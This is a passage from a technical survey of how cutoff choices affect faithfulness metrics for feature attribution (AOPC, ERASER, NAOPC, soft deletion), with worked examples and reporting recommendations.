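where $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of cutoffs and $r_{ik}$ is the set of tokens selected at the $k$th one. The term for $k = 0$ is zero because nothing has been deleted yet. The formula therefore adds up five scores and divides by six, so the result is a sixth lower than the ordinary mean. This does not affect the ranking, but it matters when comparing numbers across papers.

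### ERASER's results

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME with random scores, which they averaged over ten runs. They used a BERT-based classifier for five data sets and a simpler one for the two with the longest texts, Evidence Inference (medical articles) and BoolQ. CoS-E contains multiple-choice questions about common sense. These are the averages for comprehensiveness, where higher is better:

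| Data | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

For sufficiency, lower is better:

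| Data | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Movie reviews | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME has the best average on both scores for six of the seven data sets. The order of the other two methods depends on the score. Gradients have better comprehensiveness than attention on every data set, but attention has better sufficiency on five.

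Some of these scores are no better than random. Attention's sufficiency of 0.122 on FEVER exactly matches the random baseline, and on e-SNLI attention does worse than random. Subtracting the baseline makes scores easier to interpret, but it cannot change the ranking, because it shifts every method's score by the same amount.

Even a large lead in the average does not show which method led at each cutoff. LIME's biggest lead in comprehensiveness over the second-best method is on e-SNLI, where LIME scores 0.437 and gradients score 0.180. Multiplying the difference by six gives a total lead of 1.54 across the five cutoffs. The lead at any one cutoff is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. LIME must therefore have led at two or more cutoffs, but gradients could have led at the other three.

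### A grid is a set of weights

In the ten-word review, method A leads at 10% and 20%, and method B leads from 30% to 50%. The average of the same scores has a different winner on different grids:

| Grid | Average of A | Average of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50% | 0.395 | 0.420 | B |
| 10, 20, 50% | 0.373 | 0.360 | A |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50% | 0.362 | 0.368 | B |

Adding the 20% cutoff to the first grid puts A ahead, and adding 30% and 40% puts B ahead again. All three grids cover the same range.

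In general, write $g(k)$ for B's lead over A at cutoff $k$, and $w_k$ for the weight of that cutoff. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Then

$$\text{B's average lead} = \sum_k w_k \, g(k)$$

In the example, $g$ is −0.20, −0.09, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.25 at the five cutoffs. An ordinary mean weights each cutoff on the grid equally and gives every other cutoff zero weight.

If B leads at every cutoff, B has the better average whatever the weights. But if A leads at even one cutoff, an experimenter can make A win by putting enough weight there. So whenever the two methods' curves cross, each method wins on some grid of cutoffs.

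Shanklin and colleagues divide each faithfulness measure into three parts: a distribution over the comparisons to make, a rule for assessing each comparison, and a rule for combining the assessments. For AOPC, the grid of cutoffs is the distribution. In their view, such choices need to be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

Averaging the same measurements with different weights can change the ranking. The trapezoidal rule, a common alternative to the ordinary mean, joins the measured points with straight lines and calculates the area under them. If we apply it to the ten-word review from 0 to 50% and divide by the width of the range, A scores 0.315 and B scores 0.296. B won the ordinary mean on the same five cutoffs, but A wins under the trapezoidal rule because the last point, where B has its largest lead, counts only half as much.

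*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* recommends averaging over the whole range of thresholds as a "threshold-free" solution. Averaging has the advantage that nobody can pick a convenient threshold, but it still gives each threshold a weight. In that experiment, LIME ranked fourth at one threshold and first at another, and averaging replaces these two ranks with a single one.

Where the average stops also matters. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) reports that AOPC rose for the first 10 to 20 alterations and then dipped, and attributes the dip to less important pixels, whose smaller effects dilute the earlier ones in an equally weighted average. That cannot be the whole reason, because removing a pixel with no effect would leave the total fall in confidence unchanged, and the average would keep rising towards it. The average can dip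 only if the model regains some confidence as more pixels change.

### Different grids, different winners

Published grids put their weight on very different parts of the curve. Four of ERASER's five cutoffs are at 20% or below. Yin and colleagues use 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) stops at 20% and uses the trapezoidal rule. Edin and colleagues delete one feature at a time until none is left, so four-fifths of the weight lies above 20%.

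The table compares these choices on the 100-word version of the review, in which each original word becomes a block of ten words. We assume that each method ranks the remaining blocks correctly after its first five. The table also includes an even grid up to 100% and the expected score of a random ordering.

| Average | A | B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapezoidal rule, 0 to 20% | 0.243 | 0.120 | 0.077 |
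| ERASER's grid and formula | 0.219 | 0.192 | 0.110 |
| 10 to 50% in steps of 10 | 0.362 | 0.368 | 0.231 |
| 10 to 100% in steps of 10 | 0.539 | 0.559 | 0.424 |
| Every single word | 0.504 | 0.524 | 0.389 |

A wins the first two averages and B wins the other three. Scores from different grids are also not comparable. A random ordering scores 0.424 on the grid up to 100%, which is higher than either method scores on the grid up to 50%.

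Including the 100% cutoff, where all methods tie, makes all the scores higher and the gaps between them smaller.

### Short texts, long texts and rounding

The same percentage cutoffs can also test different things on different data sets, because the number of tokens they cover depends on document length. The table shows this number for each of ERASER's cutoffs in a document of average length.

| Document | Length | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
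|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI sentence | 16 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Movie review | 774 | 7.7 | 39 | 77 | 155 | 387 |
| Evidence Inference article | 4,761 | 48 | 238 | 476 | 952 | 2,381 |

In Evidence Inference, the passages annotators marked as evidence average about 39 tokens, so the smallest cutoff removes more than a typical passage. A flip within the top 48 tokens would not show up on the grid.

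Each e-SNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the smallest cutoff, 1%, is less than one token of the pair. DeYoung and colleagues do not specify in the paper how to round. For a 16-token sentence, rounding down deletes 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 tokens at the five cutoffs, so the first two test nothing. Rounding up deletes 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, so the deletion of the top token counts twice.

Rounding can change the size of a lead. On the original ten-word review, ERASER's cutoffs select 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5 words if we round down, and A leads by 0.187 to 0.180. If we round up, they select 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5 words, and A leads by 0.293 to 0.220. The lead is eleven times as large because A's best cutoff, one word, counts three times instead of once.

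ferret, a software library for evaluating explanations of language models, avoids this kind of double counting. If a cutoff selects the same tokens as the previous one, the code leaves it out of the average. With one-word deletions at 1, 5 and 10%, ERASER's grid would shrink to three cutoffs on a ten-word review. But the grid then varies from input to input, and a data set with texts of mixed lengths has no single grid.

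ferret also lets users define cutoffs by attribution score instead of by percentage or number of tokens. As with the thresholds on the skin photographs, this can select a different number of tokens for each method, so two methods can get different averages even if they rank the words identically.

Deleting one feature at a time and averaging over every step avoids rounding, but the result still depends on the input's length. On the ten-word review, B leads this average by 0.020. If we add 90 irrelevant words and both methods rank them last, B's lead falls to 0.002, because the methods tie at 90 of the 100 steps.

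### Sampling cutoffs at random

Testing every feature is expensive for long texts and large images. A cheaper option is to draw some of the cutoffs at random and average over those. Møller and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If the scores on a curve lie within a range of width 1, and an experimenter draws $n$ of the $d$ possible cutoffs without repeats, then

$$P\big(|\text{estimate} - \text{full average}| > t\big) \le 2\exp\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{1-(n-1)/d}\right)$$

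For an average movie review of 774 tokens, 150 random cutoffs keep the error within 0.1 with at least 95% probability. Keeping it within 0.05 takes 379 cutoffs, almost half of them. The number needed grows much more slowly than the input. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 possible cutoffs, but 184 are enough for an error of 0.1.

These numbers are for the worst case. A second version of the bound uses the variance of the scores along the curve and needs far fewer cutoffs if the curve is fairly flat. With a standard deviation of 0.1, 39 cutoffs would be enough for the movie review. Both versions apply to one method on one input. In an average over a data set, the errors partly cancel if the experimenter draws new cutoffs for each input.

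The bound does not apply to fixed grids like ERASER's, because their cutoffs are not random. It also does not help decide whether the full average is the right target. On the 100-word review, a large enough random sample of cutoffs would correctly show that B has the higher average over all cutoffs, even though A is the better method at 10%.

### Normalising for the model and the input

AOPC also has a weakness in comparisons between models, because the highest and lowest scores that any ordering can achieve depend on the model and the input. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with four small models, each with four features and an output of 1.0. Two are the additive models from the earlier example, one with its evidence spread over several features and the other with most of it in one. The other two have a pair of features worth 0.7 and a pair worth 0.3. In one, either feature of a pair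 is enough to produce the pair's full value, and in the other both are necessary.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Position of 0.70 between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, evidence spread out | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Additive, evidence concentrated | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| One feature of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 | Above the highest |
| Both features are necessary | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.18 |

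An AOPC of 0.70 would be good for the first model, impossible for the third and poor for the last. A perfect ordering scores 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, so the raw scores differ even though the two orderings are equally faithful.

Normalized AOPC (NAOPC) rescales each score to its position between the two limits:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}}{\text{AOPC}_{\uparrow} - \text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}}$$

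$\text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}$ and $\text{AOPC}_{\uparrow}$ are the lowest and highest scores that any ordering can get for the same model and input. The best comprehensiveness score is 1. Edin and colleagues calculate sufficiency by deleting the lowest-ranked features first, so the best sufficiency score is 0.

They offer two ways to find the limits. The exact version tries every order of removing the words, which means 479 million orderings for a 12-word text. It could be faster, because the model's output depends only on which words are missing, not on the order they were removed. Twelve words give only 4,096 combinations, so an experimenter could run the model once on each and search the stored results. But the number of combinations doubles with every additional word.

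The approximate version is a beam search like Zhou and Shah's, run once for each limit. If it keeps $B$ partial orderings at each step, a text with $N$ features takes about $B \times N^2$ model runs, compared with $N$ for an ordinary AOPC. Keeping five orderings was enough on most data sets. With BERT on one A100 GPU, that took about a minute for a text of 100 features and ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. AGNews needed 1,000 orderings for stable results, possibly because the models there rely on combinations of words. If the search misses the true limits, a very good ordering can score above 1.

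Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, the upper limit of the AOPC score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They also found eleven published studies that compared raw AOPC scores across models, and they argue that those studies' conclusions may need to be re-examined.

The next table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation on longer texts. A value of 1 means that the order did not change.

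| Data | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AGNews | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods. Edin and colleagues call this consistent across all data sets, but the order of the models did not change for sufficiency on SNLI. They conclude that normalisation is unnecessary for comparing methods on a single model, though they say they tested too few models and tasks to be sure.

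The rankings of methods did change a little, because scores are averaged over inputs. On any one input, normalisation subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same number, so it cannot change their order. In the average, however, it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range of possible scores. Suppose method A leads by 0.10 on an input where scores can vary by 0.80, and method B leads by 0.05 on an input where they can vary by only 0.10. A has the better raw average. After normalisation, A's lead is 0.125 and B's is 0.50, so B has the better average.

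### Why normalised scores still depend on the grid

NAOPC corrects for the model and the input but keeps the weights on the cutoffs. Edin and colleagues give every deletion step equal weight, and an experimenter could normalise the average on any other grid in the same way. On the ten-word review this gives:

| Grid | Lowest possible | Highest possible | NAOPC of A | NAOPC of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
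| 10, 20, 50% | 0.027 | 0.493 | 0.743 | 0.714 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50% | 0.030 | 0.544 | 0.646 | 0.658 |

A still wins on the first grid and B on the second.

A perfect normalised score does not guarantee good results at every cutoff either. In the example with two synonyms, where no ordering is best at every cutoff, the order a, b, c has the highest possible average over all three deletions. Its NAOPC for comprehensiveness is therefore 1, even though deleting its top word does not lower the model's confidence.

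## Can the cutoff be chosen on principle, or avoided?

Averaging over cutoffs requires a choice of weights, so some researchers have looked for a reason to prefer one cutoff, and others for a test that needs no cutoff. The candidates for a single k come from human annotators, convention, the attribution scores and the purpose of the explanation.

### As many words as people mark

DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark sets k for each data set to the average length of the evidence that people marked. Comprehensiveness then measures how far the model's confidence falls when we delete as many tokens as a person would use to justify the answer. This needs only one deletion per input, and nobody can tune k to favour a particular method. But ERASER's results table reports the average over five cutoffs, so it does not show how the methods rank at the cutoff based on human evidence.

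The main objection is that a model may rely on more or fewer words than people mark. If a classifier has learned to spot one giveaway word, the cutoff should be one word, however much evidence a person would cite. The cutoff may need to be far larger than the human count for a classifier that adds up weak signals from a whole review. The number of words people mark relates to plausibility, so using it as the cutoff brings plausibility into a test of faithfulness.

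The length of the marked evidence also depends on the instructions. In the validation set of movie reviews, the original annotators had marked 7.45% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the evidence in 50 reviews, the share was 19.1%. Setting k to these shares would delete 58 and 148 tokens, respectively, from a review of average length. In Evidence Inference, the share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. The unit of annotation matters too, since people marked whole sentences in most of the data sets but shorter passages in the movie reviews.

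### A shared convention

Sanyal and Ren use 20% in all their main tables and give no reason for it. A shared cutoff removes one difference between papers and stops authors from choosing the k that suits their method, but any other number would do this equally well if everyone adopted it.

Studies follow no single convention for choosing k. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, list earlier studies that used one or two tokens, five tokens, ten tokens, 10% of the input, or a quarter of the average input length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses one to five tokens for short inputs.

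Results at a fixed 20% cutoff can also be unrepresentative of the rest of the curve. *ICE* (2026) compares attention scores with gradients on German and French text, using GPT-2 and the newer LFM2-2.6B. Each cell gives the percentage win rate for attention, then for gradients, and higher is better.

| Model and language | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, German | 47.2, 54.5 | 52.7, 46.2 | 57.0, 49.7 | 61.7, 47.1 | 66.6, 42.0 |
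| LFM2, German | 42.2, 50.9 | 52.3, 47.0 | 46.1, 51.1 | 49.3, 52.1 | 55.2, 55.9 |
| GPT-2, French | 48.1, 48.7 | 49.0, 49.6 | 48.2, 49.8 | 47.6, 49.2 | 47.7, 50.2 |
| LFM2, French | 76.6, 60.2 | 64.0, 66.9 | 66.2, 71.8 | 77.1, 75.3 | 79.1, 78.1 |

For LFM2 in German, attention leads at only one of the five cutoffs, 20%. For LFM2 in French, gradients lead at 20%, but attention leads by 16.4 points at 10%. Only GPT-2 in French has the same winner at all five. Many of the gaps are small and the table has no margins of error, so some of these flips may be noise. The flip for GPT-2 in German is harder to dismiss as noise, because gradients lead by 7.3 points at 10% and attention leads by 24.6 points at 50%.

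### A length read from the scores

Kamp and colleagues proposed in 2023 to let the scores determine k separately for each method and each input. Their procedure, dynamic top-k, looks for local peaks:

1. Calculate the mean attribution score of the tokens in the input.
2. Find every token that scores higher than both its left and its right neighbour.
3. Keep those that also score above the mean. Their number is k.

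The comparison with neighbours is there because adjacent high scores often belong to the same phrase. Take an invented eight-word review with these scores:

| The | truly | superb | cast | saves | a | weak | script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The mean is 0.17. "Superb", "saves" and "weak" are peaks, but "weak" is below the mean, so k is 2 and the procedure selects "superb" and "saves". Ordinary top-k with k = 2 would select "superb" and "truly". Dynamic top-k therefore changes which tokens are selected as well as how many, so deleting the peaks no longer tests the method's ordering.

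Kamp and colleagues tried the procedure on e-SNLI with DistilBERT and six attribution methods, and measured how well the methods agreed. For two methods that select the sets $A$ and $B$, their agreement score reduces to

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|A| + |B|}{2\,|A \cup B|}$$

which is 0.5 if the sets have no token in common and 1 if they are identical. Dynamic top-k mainly helped gradient times input and a plain form of integrated gradients, without the usual multiplication by the input. These two had agreed least with the other methods. The gains were small, at most 0.02 for any pair compared with a fixed k of 4, the average number of tokens that people highlighted. Compared with a fixed k above 5 there was no gain.

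Even these gains may come partly from larger sets, since two methods that each select many tokens will overlap by chance. Kamp and colleagues (2024) checked this by shuffling each method's scores within a sentence and measuring the agreement between the original and shuffled versions. Plain integrated gradients agreed slightly more with its own shuffled scores (0.60) than with the other five methods (0.58 to 0.59).

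They traced the problem to negative scores, which lower the mean and so let weak peaks pass the threshold. They therefore replaced the mean of all scores with the mean of the positive ones. The table shows the average k under each threshold.

| Method | Mean of all scores | Mean of positive scores |
|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| LIME | 5.34 | 3.56 |
| Gradient | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Gradient times input | 6.83 | 3.51 |
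| Integrated gradients, plain | 7.30 | 3.47 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 5.68 | 3.83 |

With the new threshold, every method agreed better with the others than with its own shuffled scores. Kamp and colleagues had also looked for thresholds that gave a k close to the human average of 4, so the procedure still depends on that average.

Neither paper includes a deletion test, and agreement between methods is not the same as faithfulness. Kamp and colleagues cautiously argue that agreement can serve as a proxy for faithfulness, because a result that different procedures reproduce is more likely to be right. They add that some methods may agree because of how they work. LIME and Partition SHAP, the pair that agreed most, both perturb the input and record the effect, so they could share the same errors.

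Using dynamic top-k to set the cutoff in a deletion test also creates a problem, because the methods then delete different numbers of tokens. Suppose it selects five words of the ten-word review for method A and four for method B. A's comprehensiveness is 0.47 and B's is 0.40, so A ranks higher, although B scores higher when both methods delete 40% of the words and when both delete 50%. Under the original threshold, plain integrated gradients selected 61% more tokens than Partition SHAP. The refinement narrows the range, but gradients still select 37% more. An experimenter could have every method delete the average number of tokens selected across the methods for each input, but k would then depend on which methods were compared.

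Chrysostomou and Aletras also choose the length separately for each input, along with the attribution method and the type of selection, but they base these choices on the model's behaviour. On MultiRC, removing the selected words reduced the model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance, to 38.0 when all three were chosen per input, and to 45.1 with the next best combination. This approach finds words that the model needs, but it searches for settings that do well on the test, so it cannot provide a neutral cutoff for comparing methods.

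### A length set by the use

Sometimes the way people use an explanation determines its length. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send, listing the "principal reasons", when they refuse credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to generate these reasons from a machine-learning model. Their method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors and lists the k factors with the largest shares.

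Shanklin and colleagues compare notices that all name the same number of reasons, a number they assume rather than derive from the law. The official guidance they cite forbids leaving out any principal reason, but a fixed limit could do so if an applicant had more principal reasons than the limit allowed.

Once a lender has decided to give applicants two reasons, k = 2 is the right cutoff for comparing methods. Applicants never see the third factor, so a method's advantage at k = 5 is irrelevant. More generally, the intended use determines k if people receive a set of known size and act only on that set. A heat map does not meet this condition, and neither does a ranked list that engineers work through until they find a fault.

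Fixing k still leaves other choices open, including the reference profile, which serves as the replacement rule. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a profile, but their illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

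The treatment of interactions is harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so the notice lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet fixing just one of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the listed factors would.

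To extend the example, we test three possible notices at k = 2. The middle column shows a deletion test, which replaces the two named factors with their reference values. The last column shows a keep-only test, which replaces the other two factors instead.

| Reasons named | Fall in risk score after replacing them | Risk score left after replacing the others |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, recent applications | 5.5 | 5.5 |
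| Missed payments, short history | 7 | 3 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 4 |

Higher is better in both columns. The second notice scores higher on the deletion test and the first scores higher on the keep-only test, so fixing k at two does not decide between them. Shanklin and colleagues consider how the notice will be used. If it is meant to help applicants find errors and improve their position, that is a reason to name a factor whose correction would remove the whole 4 points. But they do not recommend ranking factors by their individual effects in every case. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so ranking by individual effects would give neither any credit.

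### Soft deletion instead of a cutoff

Zhao and Aletras think that how many tokens to display is a practical matter, but that the choice of method should take every token into account. They also compared individual cutoffs and found no best one. On MultiRC, moving the cutoff from 20% to 30% raised the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores (scaled so that higher is better) but made the tests worse at distinguishing real explanations from random ones.

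Their alternative is to remove part of every token. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and soft deletion sets a random selection of those numbers to zero. The share that survives depends on the token's attribution score, $a_i$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the token's vector and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of ones and zeros, each a one with probability $q_i$. For soft sufficiency, $q_i = a_i$, so a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers. For soft comprehensiveness, $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so the same token keeps about 20%.

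Zhao and Aletras divide the resulting fall in probability by the fall when the whole input is zero. Write $D$ for that total fall, and $d_{\text{remove}}$ and $d_{\text{keep}}$ for the falls in the two soft tests, with any rise in probability counted as zero. Their formulas then simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{D}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{keep}}}{D}$$

NC and NS stand for normalised comprehensiveness and normalised sufficiency. Higher is better for both, whereas in ERASER lower sufficiency is better.

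These scores can distinguish two methods that select the same top words but weight them differently, which a deletion test at a single cutoff cannot do. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports them alongside the ordinary AOPC scores, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) uses both hard and soft versions in its study of hate-speech detection.

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft scores with the ordinary ones by measuring diagnosticity, which is how often a test rates an attribution method's explanation above random scores for the same input. The ordinary scores were averages over ERASER's five cutoffs.

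| Test | Ordinary | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons across methods and data sets. But soft sufficiency rated the real explanation higher than a random one less than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Ties may account for some of this, since the formula counts only clear wins. Diagnosticity also assumes that an attribution method's scores are more faithful than random ones, which may not hold for every input.

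### Controlling how much each method keeps

In soft deletion, the scores determine how much of the input survives, so a method with higher scores on average keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan identified this weakness in 2026. Suppose two methods rank all words identically, but the second gives every word half the score that the first does. The second keeps half as much text in the soft sufficiency test and will probably do worse, although a deletion test would give both methods the same result at every k.

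Huang and Chan studied a version of the soft scores for language models that generate text. It keeps or zeroes each token's whole vector at random, and measures the change in the model's probabilities for every possible next token instead of just one class. If the input has $m$ tokens with scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the expected share that survives in the sufficiency test is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

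On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this share varied widely between methods. In the table below, value zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation inside the model, and saliency is the plain gradient.

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
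| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, just behind Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM. These two kept about three times as many words as any other method. Value zeroing kept the fewest and came last.

The correction is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and input so that the expected share equals a common target $\pi$:

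$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, a method that gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01 would keep 1.4 words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the method keeps two words on average, or $\pi = 0.5$. The order of the words does not change. In the comprehensiveness test, $\pi$ is the expected share of words that the test removes.

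With this control, the ranking in the IMDb sufficiency test almost reversed. Random scores fell from second place to last, attention and value zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two, and Grad-ELLM lost first place. Removing the bias may not explain all of the change, because the new results average over many values of $\pi$, whereas the original test used one value per method.

The controlled version of comprehensiveness is less convincing. On SST-2, it ranked random scores first with one of the two main language models and second with the other. Huang and Chan argue that their measures don't favour evenly spread scores, because random scores are the most even of all and yet perform poorly. Random scores do perform poorly on sufficiency, but not on comprehensiveness for SST-2.

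Even with equal retention, the test still depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Scores of 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4 have the same average as 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 and rank the words identically, but they keep the top word much less often. Huang and Chan consider this an advantage because they want to reward scores that work well as probabilities of importance. However, a method can then do well on the soft tests and badly on the ordinary ones. When Huang and Chan added words back in order of importance and counted changed predictions, Grad-ELLM beat only random scores and one other method, ReAGent, on both models.

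$\pi$ is again a cutoff that somebody has to choose. If the scores were all ones and zeros, $\pi$ would be exactly the share of tokens that a hard cutoff keeps. The uncontrolled soft scores had a similar cutoff, but each method set its own through its average score, much as each method sets its own length in dynamic top-k. Huang and Chan take the area under the curve over 19 values of $\pi$, which is again an average over a grid. The choice of grid still matters, because a grid that stopped at one half would omit the range where most methods beat random scores.

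## How should a comparison across cutoffs be reported?

No single cutoff suits every purpose, and an average only moves the choice into its weights. A fair report therefore gives results at several cutoffs, in enough detail for readers to see where the ranking changes and whether the change could be noise. This procedure works for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the log-odds score:

1. Choose the grid, the replacement rule and the rounding rule before running the comparison.
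2. Test every method on the same inputs, along with several random orderings.
3. Plot all the curves, and give each method's score and rank at every cutoff.
4. Name the two cutoffs between which any pair of methods changes places, with a margin of error for the gap on each side.
5. Give an average only together with its grid and formula.
6. Repeat the ranking separately for short and long inputs.

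### Decisions to make in advance

Experimenters should choose the grid of cutoffs before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen two curves cross can choose cutoffs that make either method win. For reviews of about 120 words, a reasonable grid is one word, then 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. It includes the two smallest cutoffs because a grid that starts at 10% can miss an early crossing. If people will use the explanation at one known length, the experimenter should name that length in advance as the main cutoff.

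Limiting a deletion test to small cutoffs can be justified. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, mask at most 15% of an image's pixels because heavily masked images no longer resemble the training data. The resulting ranking applies only to cutoffs up to 15%.

A pilot study can help with these choices if it uses separate inputs. Gevaert and colleagues try many tests and replacement rules on 64 images and discard those that rank the methods too differently from one image to the next. This would be a bad way to choose cutoffs, because rankings are likely to be least consistent near a crossing, so the cutoffs that reveal the crossing would be discarded.

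A report should state the replacement rule for each test. On ImageNet photographs, Gevaert and colleagues compared replacing pixels with a constant value, a blur and random values. Deletion scores under any two of these rules correlated at 0.75 to 0.87. For insertion, which adds the top pixels to a blank image, the correlation between constant and random values was only 0.54. Insertion may be more sensitive to the rule because replacement values fill most of the image for much of the test.

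A phrase such as "10% of words, rounded up" and the resulting number of words for an input of typical length are enough to explain the rounding.

### Curves, ranks and crossings

The random curve shows how much of each score to expect from a random ordering. This level is rarely zero and can vary between inputs. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) makes this point about models that take DNA as input, where a common test is whether an attribution overlaps the site where a known protein binds. The paper reports that the overlap expected by chance varies 3.6-fold across 268 such proteins. In a deletion test, a flip between two methods that do no better than random is no reason to choose either.

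A table should give both ranks and scores, because ranks make flips easy to find but don't show how large the gaps are. If one method leads at every tested cutoff, a paper might limit its claim to those cutoffs by writing, "A had higher comprehensiveness than B at all six tested cutoffs, from one word to 50%. Its smallest lead was 0.04, at 50%."

If the curves cross, the report should give the range of cutoffs where each method leads. For the ten-word review with methods A and B, the result would be "A leads at 10 and 20%, and B leads at 30, 40 and 50%."

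A report that averages scores across cutoffs should state the formula as well as the cutoffs used. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses ERASER's five cutoffs but divides the sum by five, while ERASER's formula divides it by six. The same curve therefore scores 20% higher than it would under ERASER's formula.

Pooling inputs of different sizes can hide changes in rank. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* splits its skin photographs by lesion size. LIME ranks fifth of seven methods on small lesions and second on large ones, while blur integrated gradients falls from second to sixth. That experiment measured overlap with the lesion, not the effect of deletion, but splitting inputs by size is also a useful precaution in deletion tests on texts of mixed length. Each group has fewer inputs, so its results are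 less precise.

### Telling a flip from noise

In an invented comparison, methods A and B explain the same 200 inputs. For each input and cutoff, we subtract B's comprehensiveness from A's. Suppose that these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 at every cutoff. The standard error of their average is then

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.0106$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.021, on either side of the average. The last column widens the intervals to allow for testing five cutoffs.

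| k | A's average lead | 95% interval | Interval corrected for five cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.020 | −0.001 to 0.041 | −0.007 to 0.047 |
| 10% | 0.010 | −0.011 to 0.031 | −0.017 to 0.037 |
| 20% | −0.010 | −0.031 to 0.011 | −0.037 to 0.017 |
| 30% | −0.025 | −0.046 to −0.004 | −0.052 to 0.002 |
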